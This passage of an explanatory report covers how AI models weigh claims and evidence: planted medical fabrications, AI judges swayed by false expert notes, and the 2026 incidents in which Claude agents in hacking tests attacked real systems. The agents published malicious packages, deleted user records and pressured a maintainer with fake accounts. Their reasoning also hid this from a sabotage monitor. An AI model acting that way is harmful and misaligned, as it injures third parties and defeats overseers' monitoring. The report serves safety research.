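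Making an answer conditional on the user's claim fails when a fabricator wants the information itself. If a model prefaces instructions for opening a lock with "if you are a locksmith", a burglar can read them just as easily.

Asking a question helps only if honest and dishonest people would answer it differently. Almost anyone who wants something from a model will say that their purpose is innocent, so asking provides practically no evidence. OpenAI tells its models never to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intent. If someone says their flight was cancelled, asking which airline cancelled it is more useful because the model can look up the answer.

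An independent check can be as simple as asking the user. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal website. The page includes instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should stop and ask the user to confirm. Whoever tampered with the page can't answer for the user, who may know whether the company ordered the changes.

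If checking a claim will take time, the model can take a reversible step in the meantime. The hotel might suspend the charge for a week while the guest gets a letter from the airline. When a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI prefers that it offer to archive them instead, so that a mistake is easy to fix.

Refusal is the last resort, and even when a model refuses, it can often help with the need behind the request. OpenAI gives the example of someone who wants to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. The insurer may really be slow, and the model can decline to help with the forgery but explain how to appeal or where to find a patient advocate. It can do this without accusing anyone of lying, which matters because some of the people it refuses will have told the truth.

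### What OpenAI asks of its models

For ordinary requests, OpenAI asks its models to assume good intentions when they can't verify what a user says. If a user says he runs a small shop and wants to know how shoplifters operate, the model should outline the common methods without asking for proof that the shop exists. OpenAI accepts that a thief could use the same answer, and treats that as misuse by the user, which it can address through its usage policies.

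A user's claims should not change how the model interprets the fixed prohibitions, even if the user warns that thousands of people will die unless it complies. There is no exception for a good cause. One prohibition covers political persuasion aimed at a particular person. In OpenAI's example, a 41-year-old father of two asks a model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments, but it should not tailor them to exploit his circumstances. This applies even though he may well be who he says he is, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they want to manipulate.

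The model therefore gives a user's word considerable weight when little depends on it, but almost none when the request is prohibited. With a fixed prohibition, the model doesn't have to estimate how likely each story is, and a fabricator gains nothing by improving one. But someone with a true and compelling reason gets the same refusal as everyone else. That seems right when a mistake could cause many deaths. It is harder to defend when the harm is modest and a reliable check is available, and the graded replies are more useful in those cases than a fixed rule.

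The examples come from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has since revised. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

### Planted details in medical cases

Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) tested whether models detect a fabricated detail when nothing draws attention to it. Doctors wrote 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The researchers gave these to six models and counted how often they accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it. With ordinary prompts, this happened in 66% of responses on average. A prompt that told the models to use only clinically validated information reduced the rate to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%.

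These fabrications should have been relatively easy to catch. General knowledge can't settle whether a guest's flight was cancelled, but an invented disease appears in no textbook, so a model with good medical knowledge has grounds for suspicion before it checks anything. The best reply would be for the model to say that it doesn't recognise the term, ask where it came from, and discuss the rest of the case.

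*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes this one as unlike real-world use because it depends on intentional misrepresentation. Doctors do not usually invent diseases when they consult a model, but they do mistype and misremember names, and a model that elaborates on an invented disease might do the same with a garbled one. The 66% is best read as a measure of how readily these models built on a false term, not how often they would mislead a doctor in practice.

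The models in the study are now old, but newer ones have shown a similar weakness outside medicine. GPT-5, for example, treated most of the false details planted in Suzgun and colleagues' news test as true. A stricter prompt only partly fixes the problem in either field. It may also lead a model to treat real but obscure diseases as fabricated, and researchers can't detect that error with a set of cases in which every planted detail is false.

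### Which source cues move a model

When reports conflict and the model can't check them, it has to decide which source to trust. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested how 13 models do this in 500 constructed scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two track records and left everything else unchanged.

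Eight of the models correctly identified the source with the better record about 99% of the time or more, but they differed widely in whether they used this information. The table shows how much the swap shifted the choices of five of them.

| Model | Shift when the track records were swapped (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 |
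| GPT-6 Sol | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues do not score either choice as correct, because the evidence does not settle which is right. But if the track records are a fair guide and nothing else separates the sources, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the better source. A model that always chose the more probable answer would switch every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

Track records hardly affected GPT-5.4's choices, but those choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether reports came from separate observations or a shared one. The order of the reports in the prompt shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, although order has no bearing on which report is true.

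Prompting could change these habits in some models. Restating the relevant facts increased the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26. Presenting the facts as a structured record and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The same changes raised the effect from 5 to 65 on Qwen3.6-27B, but it stayed below 1 on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A model that can identify the better source may therefore need an explicit instruction to rely on it, and the instruction does not always work.

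The stronger models performed almost equally well when the prompt included a trusted record that settled the question, answering correctly about 97% of the time or more. This supports the emphasis on checkability, because a model with a reliable record doesn't have to weigh sources, a skill that varies widely among these models.

None of the sources in these scenarios stood to gain from a false report, and the researchers supplied the track records. In a real conversation, a fabricator can invent an excellent track record along with his story. A model that responds strongly to stated reliability, as GPT-6 Sol did, shows good judgement when the record comes from an independent source, but it is easy to fool when the claimant supplies the record.

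### When suspicion is the worse mistake

Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, since nothing in his experience of a hot climate suggested that water could freeze. The prince was still wrong, and so was the chatbot that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

Disbelieving a report of a real emergency can cause serious harm. If a user writes that the kitchen smells strongly of gas, OpenAI's recommended reply suggests leaving the area and contacting the emergency services or the gas supplier, without asking for proof. A false report would waste a few sentences, but if the report is true and the model hesitates, someone may die. If hesitating over a true report were 10,000 times as bad as acting on a false one, the model should act whenever the chance that the report is true exceeds about 0.01%. Even a claim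 that is true only 9% of the time would be far above that threshold.

A model should almost automatically believe a claimed emergency when the claim would get the user only safety advice, but not when it would get them something that could hurt another person. Suppose a user says that a relative is in danger and asks for a stranger's home address. A stalker could tell the same story, and the stranger would be the one harmed by a mistake. The model should withhold the address and urge the user to call the police, who can find it themselves and send someone there. This gets better help to a person with a real emergency without giving a stalker anything useful.

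Some honest people also fail checks, and probably not at random. In the hotel example, 5 of the 99 honest guests fail to produce a valid flight number. These probably include people with a dead phone, a poor grasp of the language or too much else to worry about that night. Of all the guests who fail, 99.5% made up their story, so the model has good reason not to waive the fee on the spot. But it can still suspend the charge and refer the guest to staff, who can call the airline.

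## Where current models give too much or too little weight to their priors

ChatGPT relied too much on its expectations when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, while the models that elaborated on invented diseases relied too much on what they read. Controlled experiments have found both errors in recent models, and at least one model makes both. In these experiments, a model's *prior* is the probability it gives an answer before it considers a new piece of evidence. The prior may come from a learned base rate, the model's own first attempt at a problem, or a figure in the prompt.

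### Rabbits with four ears

Anyone looking at a picture of a rabbit with four ears can see that it doesn't have the usual two. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can see this too. They used an image generator to make 554 matched pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a familiar subject with the normal number of some part, and the other differs only in showing an abnormal number, such as a car with six wheels. Sixteen models then answered multiple-choice questions about how many of the parts there were.

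On average, the models answered correctly for 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the normal number, whereas models that were just bad at counting would have given more varied wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, while the open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%. The human scores slightly overstate how well one person would do, because each answer is the majority view of 25 people, but those people saw each picture for only a few seconds.

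A model that weighed its prior correctly would still make some of these errors if its vision were unreliable. Suppose it mistakenly sees four ears on 5% of ordinary rabbits, and one rabbit picture in 10,000 really shows four. Among 10,000 pictures, it will seem to see four ears about 501 times and be right once, so it should answer "two". A warning that some pictures are altered should make it give more weight to what it sees. If a fifth of the pictures really show four ears, it will be right about 2,000 of the times it sees four and wrong about 400, so it should answer "four".

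Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models such a warning, which ended "Count only what you actually see." Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose only to 53.8%, while people who read the same warning scored 97.8%. This is the best evidence in the study that the models give their priors too much weight, because the warning removed the main justification for relying on them.

Recognising the subject seems to be part of the cause. Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The researchers also made 14 of the models attend more to the relevant region of the picture. This added 3.3 points with no new information, so the models must have been underusing some of the information they already had. Both gains are small compared with the gap between models and people.

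Models overlooked missing parts much more often than extra ones, perhaps because an extra part is visible in the picture. They gave the normal number for 64–67% of the pictures with a part removed, such as an animal with three legs, and for 22–36% of those with a part added.

The main tests were run with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy by an average of only 3.8 points. That comparison left out the study's two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results do not show how well the strongest systems count when they can reason step by step.

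### Medical cases with a twist

Something similar happens in text. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar medical pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient on a blood thinner has symptoms that would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but the question also says that the patient has no brain. In another, rechecking a blood pressure reading is the obvious step but makes no sense, and OpenAI's o1 recommended taking it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

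The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 52% correctly and o1 answered 48%, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. These models date from around the end of 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The physicians' results show that many of the questions are less clear-cut than a broken leg, since most of the five answered wrongly on 20 of them. About half the questions offer the option of seeking more information, so the right answer depends partly on how certain a doctor should be before acting. *Medmarks* (2026) includes the questions in a larger collection of medical tests.

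A later test covers newer models and isolates the decisive detail better. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 matched pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. For each pair, they took an ordinary case and replaced only the evidence that separates the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival became correct. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed ordinary cases for which the model gives the same diagnosis on the altered version. The rate leaves out ordinary cases the model gets wrong, so not knowing the original disease isn't counted as failing to respond to the new evidence.

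Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems and found that the leading models diagnosed ordinary cases well but often kept the old diagnosis after the evidence had changed. They sorted GPT-5's errors into three kinds: it missed the decisive evidence in over 35%, noticed it but reasoned too little about it in 43%, and explained it away in 22%.

The models made these errors because the altered cases resembled typical cases of the first disease overall, not because the models overestimated how common a disease is. The researchers chose cases in which the two diagnoses had started out almost equally probable, so neither had a higher base rate. Some of the altered cases may also have been ambiguous, since a language model wrote the changes and three others, including GPT-5, vetted them. But four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them.

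### When the prompt supplies the prior

A model that monitors a hospital patient may see its own earlier assessment along with the latest readings. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026), Zeng and Zhang took the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients and asked models for the chance that each would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. The shift was 24.5 points when they asked instead about the risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure.

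Whether 26 points is too much depends on where the earlier estimate came from. Suppose it rested on information that the readings leave out, such as a specialist's examination. It would then be a genuine prior, and a correct reasoner would multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio of the readings:

| Likelihood ratio of the readings | Risk after a prior of 10% | Risk after a prior of 90% | Shift |
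|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| 4 | 31% | 97% | 67 points |
| 25 | 74% | 99.6% | 26 points |

By this standard, a shift of 26 points is justified only if the readings favour one outcome by about 25 to 1. Qwen3-8B extracted much less information from them than that. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who would not, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that extracts so little from the readings should stay close to a genuine prior, so on this interpretation Qwen3-8B gave the prior too little weight.

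But the prompt presented the figure as a previous assessment of the same patient. The model also had a summary of the past 24 hours of readings, which went back to admission because the study covered only each patient's first day in intensive care. An earlier estimate based on those readings adds almost nothing to them, and giving it weight counts the same evidence twice. A correct reasoner would hardly have changed its estimate. On this interpretation, which fits the experiment better, nearly all of the 26 points is error.

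The study found a similar result in a more natural test, where Qwen3-8B saw the estimate it had actually made earlier. Its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Average error also grew in the seven other models Zeng and Zhang tested, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date reduced that estimate's influence by only 1.3 points and made the new estimates slightly less accurate.

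### How much of its first answer a model keeps

To measure the weight of a prior directly, researchers need a model's probabilities before and after it sees the evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, did this with arithmetic. One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a calculator that wrongly reports 137. The measurement has three steps:

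1. Before showing the model any report, record how probable it considers 137 and 127. The logarithm of the first probability divided by the second is the initial log-odds of the wrong answer.
2. Show the model the report of 137 and record the same quantity again. This is the final log-odds.
3. Repeat this with other wrong answers to the same problem, such as 138, then plot the final log-odds against the initial log-odds and find the slope of the line.

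In its logarithmic form, Bayes' rule adds the log of the likelihood ratio to the initial log-odds. If every report has the same likelihood ratio, a wrong answer that starts one unit higher also finishes one unit higher, and the slope is 1. Kawada and Kellis allow for other slopes by writing, in effect:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the report

Here w is the weight on the prior, and it works like the exponent λ that Liu and colleagues found for word frequencies. When w = 0, the model's answer doesn't depend on its prior.

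In the nine models that did the arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower in every model when the report came from a tool than when it came from a user. The table gives the figures for five of them. To interpret w, suppose a model initially considers 137 a hundred times as probable as 138. A Bayesian's odds that the report is correct should then be a hundred times as high after a report of 137 as after a report of 138.

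| Model | w, user's report | The factor of 100 becomes | w, tool's report | The factor of 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 50 | 0.44 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 17 | 0.42 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 16 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 7.6 | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 4.0 | 0.11 | 1.7 |

A slope below 1 is not always a mistake. The benchmark assumes that a source is equally likely to report any wrong answer, but people tend to make plausible mistakes. If a user were ten times as likely to report 137 by mistake as 138, a report of 137 would be weaker evidence by a factor of ten, and the correct slope in the example would be 0.5. This might justify some of the low slopes for users, but it does not explain why the slopes were even lower for tools, since a faulty calculator is less likely than a person to make plausible errors.

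Giving the prior too little weight does the most harm when the model can solve the problem by itself. On one set of problems, models answered 76% correctly by themselves but only 22% when given a wrong answer close to the right one. On problems they almost never solved, the same kind of wrong answer raised their success rate from 0.4% to 16%, presumably because it gave them an approximate answer to start from.

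The models accepted some wrong answers more often than others. Gemma-4-31B accepted a reported answer 65% of the time if it matched the model's own most common mistake, but only 6% of the time for comparable answers that did not. A tool that shares a model's mistakes is therefore more dangerous than one that makes as many errors at random. It is also a poor independent check, because the two may agree on an answer only because they make the same mistake.

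### Answers the models had already rejected

Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models check a proposed answer when they are able to. They gave 12 models logic puzzles that require setting a list of variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions can be very hard to find but are easy to check by going through the conditions. When the prompt proposed a solution that broke a condition, the models adopted it 93–100% of the time. When asked separately whether the same solutions were valid, with room to write out their working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of them. Qwen3-32B rejected all of them in this separate check, even though it had adopted all of them when the prompt proposed them.

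The gap also appeared in problems from physics and molecular biology. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, the model adopted more than 80% of the wrong answers that it had rejected when asked to check them.

The models may not have known that the answers they used were wrong. Ten of the 12 did no better than chance at judging a whole logic solution when they had to reply in one word, so they seem to have needed written working to find the error. They seldom wrote this working unprompted. On the science problems, ten of the models typically wrote 33 tokens or fewer before answering, although they could write up to 4,096. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 45% of the wrong answers when it wrote least and 21% when it wrote most, compared with 93% when it had to answer immediately. Much of the gap may therefore come from models skipping checks they could have done.

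All 12 models have open weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

### Judges that drop their own findings

Stronger models can fail even after doing the check. Developers increasingly use AI judges to decide whether another AI system has completed a task, and give them tools to inspect the result. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added a one-sentence note to the instructions of four such judges, telling them that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict. This verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge had given without the note. The false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

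One judge, asked whether an agent had moved a database successfully, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but then failed the agent because the note said some requirements were unmet. Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was also a judge, compared the judges' records with and without the note. They classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as cases like this, where the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

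In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, a note stating that the work contained a particular error influenced the judge far more than one asking it to check for that error. Notes also had more effect when they said "definitely" rather than "might", and when they were attributed to a domain expert rather than an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

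Deferring to an expert is sometimes right, and the notes also corrected some of the judges' mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that, without any protection, a note overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. After they added a line telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews, these figures fell to 5% and 12%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the judge is right when it disagrees with a note. If that share is A, the proportion of disagreements that end in a correct verdict is:

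- without the extra line: 0.82A + 0.30(1 − A)
- with the extra line: 0.95A + 0.12(1 − A)

The second is larger only when A is above about 58%. A developer whose expert reviewers win half of their disagreements with the judge would do better to leave the line out.

### One surprising result

Models may also overreact to a single unexpected fact, though the evidence for this is weaker. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues gave people and Llama-3.1-70B short descriptions of sports tournaments and asked how strong each athlete was. When a fast competitor lost once to a slower one, the model often concluded that they were equally fast, or that the slower one was faster, even though the other results suggested that the loser was faster.

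Suppose the faster of two athletes wins 80% of their races. As with heads and tails in the coin experiments, only the number of wins minus losses matters, so after four wins and one loss, the odds that an athlete is the faster one are still 64 to 1 (4³). People came closer than the model to the answers of programs that did this sort of calculation explicitly. Wong and colleagues call their analysis tentative because it rests on reading through examples from one model, which is now old. They expected newer reasoning models to do better.

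### What might reconcile the two errors

The same model can make both errors. Gemma-4-31B often gave the normal number for altered pictures, and it also gave too little weight to its own arithmetic. A more promising explanation than differences between models is that models rely too much on the prior when a familiar pattern hides a detail the prompt doesn't point out, and too little when someone asserts a specific answer.

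On this view, the intensive-care result belongs with the calculator and the expert's note. Zeng and Zhang call the 10% or 90% a prior, but the prompt gave it as a specific figure, and the model's answer moved towards it. The pictures and the altered medical cases differ because the misleading expectation came from training and nobody stated the correct answer.

Several details of the experiments support the explanation. The warning in *CounterCount* that some numbers might be unusual did not give a number, and it had little effect. The AI judges responded to claims much more than to requests to check. Kawada and Kellis also placed a wrong number in the same position in the prompt but described it as the answer to an unrelated problem. A Llama model then adopted it 33% of the time, compared with 86% when it was proposed as the answer to the problem at hand.

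Other results don't fit this explanation so well. The user who asked ChatGPT about Maduro's capture asserted a very specific event, and ChatGPT denied it. The small models that Gupta and colleagues tested mostly went on favouring heads after reading how often the coin landed on heads. Perhaps an assertion sways a model only if the model finds it reasonably plausible, or if it states the answer itself rather than a fact that implies the answer, but these conditions were added after seeing the results. Nobody asserted an answer in the sports stories either, so they fit only if a conspicuous fact counts as an assertion, which would make the explanation much harder to test.

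A simpler explanation, that models err in both directions because they answer without enough thought, probably accounts for some of the errors but not all of them. It fits the models that adopted broken solutions after writing almost nothing, but not the Claude judges, which did the work and then did not use it. Reasoning also improved results on the altered pictures only slightly, which gives the explanation little support.

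If the explanation based on assertions is right, telling a model to trust its input more, or less, will tend to reduce one error and increase the other. The model instead needs to look harder for details that nobody has pointed out and be slower to accept answers it is given.

Researchers could test this explanation directly by adding captions to the *CounterCount* pictures. For a rabbit with four ears, they could compare four prompts: one with no caption, one saying the rabbit has four ears, one saying it has five, and one only asking the model to look carefully at the ears. The explanation predicts that many models will answer "four" after the true caption and "five" after the false one, and that the request to look carefully will change little. The explanation would be wrong if models still answered "two" whatever the caption said. If the request worked as well as the true caption, the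 models' problem with these pictures would be inattention, and it would not matter whether anyone had asserted an answer.

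## A documented failure: agents that took the real internet for a simulation

AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, often work in simulated environments. Developers test agents' hacking skills on simulated networks, so an agent that expects its targets to be simulated is nearly always right. In 2026, a test accidentally gave several Claude models access to the real internet, and they broke into strangers' systems, expecting them to be simulated. In September, Anthropic, which makes the models, published a long assessment of four such incidents. The assessment is unusually informative because Anthropic could rerun the models from any point with the evidence changed.

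### The four incidents

All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then reached a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and deleted user records. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. While searching for it, the model broke into an unrelated system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight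 times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it ended up attacking a third party.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

### How far the expectation was justified

At the start of each run, the models had good reason to expect a simulation. The prompt implied it, and people who build these exercises add realistic details on purpose, so one convincing website is weak evidence that a target is real. Accidents are also rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into a real system.

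An ordinary simulation can imitate a handful of websites, but it cannot give the right response at every address a model tries. Once a model has reached many unrelated public services, the only plausible explanations left are a configuration error that connected the test to the real internet and a replica of much of the internet. If 1 test in 20,000 were connected by mistake and 1 in a million had such a replica, the odds would be 50 to 1 that the internet was real.

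Early on, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package there would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for its secure connections, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake about the dates on its search results.

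### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each tool output from the incident to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. It then compared the answers with the reasoning the model had written during the incident. For the internal research model, Anthropic used only the part of the run in which the model was trying to work out whether the internet was real. Developers could run the same comparison on other agents' transcripts.

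| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances judged the output real | 79% | 66% |
| Reasoning in the incident called it real | 1% | 31% |
| Reasoning called it simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Reasoning called it ambiguous | not reported | 24% |
| Reasoning took no position | 27% | 7% |

Mythos 5 could therefore recognise most of the evidence, but it did not do so during the run. The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the error somewhat. The separate instances were answering a direct question, while the 1% counts remarks that the model volunteered. Unlike those instances, the model in the run had also read in its prompt that there was no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to lean towards a simulation.

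But a prior should affect only the conclusion, not whether a piece of evidence counts for or against it. Someone who is 99% sure that a network is simulated can still admit that a genuine security certificate is evidence against that. Mythos 5 tended to treat signs of reality as further signs of an elaborate simulation. For example, when automated security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. A model that uses its prior to explain away each sign counts that prior again every time, so its conclusion may stay the same however many signs it sees.

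Mythos 5's answers even moved in the wrong direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged about 88% of the time that they might. That rate had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and it was close to zero when the model published the package. It later rose to about 30%.

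The model's reasoning also misled a second AI system, a monitor that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when Anthropic gave it the full transcript, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results.

### Replaying the incidents

The isolation test shows only what the model could recognise. To investigate what would have stopped it, Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from chosen points.

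One set of replays began at action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Mythos 5 said that the target might be real in about 11% of replays. Adding signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, raised that share to about 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. In one replay it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

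A blunter edit worked. Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In replays with that line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, meaning that the model was allowed to touch nothing else. The effect depended on how recently the model had read it:

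| Model's own turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The instruction was still in the transcript three turns later, and nobody had withdrawn it. Developers who rely on such limits would benefit from repeating them just before a risky action, as well as in the opening prompt.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of detail. It already described its target as a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so it engaged with the site in about two-thirds of replays whether or not it saw a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read pages or data. A firm note from the operator cut engagement to zero.

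The internal research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off every time.

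### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour in July 2026. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

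In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with a simulator in place of the internet. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model does not run out of space. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, such as that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.

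With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations and attempts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's single line stopped the original plan, while the institute's 16 clarifications did not. This may be partly because Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, whereas the clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. The success of "DO NOT ATTACK" also suggests that a direct prohibition influences the model much more than facts that imply one.

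Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked while admitting the harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and conduct in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The researchers also identified 15 types of invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was planted. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution. In 21%, it noted that the project matched the exercise's theme, but it had found the project by searching for that theme.

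All the invalid reasons favoured a simulation. This is partly expected, because a model that has decided someone is simulated will give reasons for thinking so. More tellingly, invalid reasons became more common as the attack went on. Järviniemi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge whether the new evidence in 25 of these runs linked the maintainer to the exercise. It judged that the evidence counted against a link in 18 runs, for a link in one, and neither way in six.

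The institute then tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5 in 1%. Anthropic's own simulated exercises counted a wider range of severe actions and were designed to provoke them. The rates there were 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 did worst in both, but the difference between Opus 5's two rates shows how much the results depend on the test.

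In these simulations, a model that says its surroundings are fake is right. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. The newer Claude models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 did that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Their better results may therefore reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both.

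### Which explanation fits

In July, Anthropic favoured the simplest explanation, that the models held a reasonable prior for too long. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had believed "arguably reasonably" that they were in a simulation. In September the company retracted this, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It has since signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. The UK institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

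Several results support the retraction. Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world effects most often near the start, whereas a reasoner who merely held a prior too long would doubt at first that the target was real and become less doubtful over time. Stronger evidence changed Mythos 5's stated view but not its conduct, which should not happen if a mistaken belief was the only thing keeping it going. The system prompt in the UK test did not say that the internet was unavailable or simulated, yet Mythos 5 still treated real people as part of the exercise.

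The models may also have learned from training to expect simulations. Much of their reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, takes place in simulated environments. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that nothing was real in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. This learned base rate probably made "simulation" the default answer in doubtful cases. But the separate instances that judged 79% of the evidence real had the same weights, and therefore the same learned base rate, so the difference must come from what the model had read and written during the run.

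Expecting a simulation also can't explain the behavior of Opus 4.7 or the early Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 said its target was real but concluded that the company was taking part. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and it concluded that the machines belonged to the exercise. Like Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, both conclusions were wrong and allowed the task to continue.

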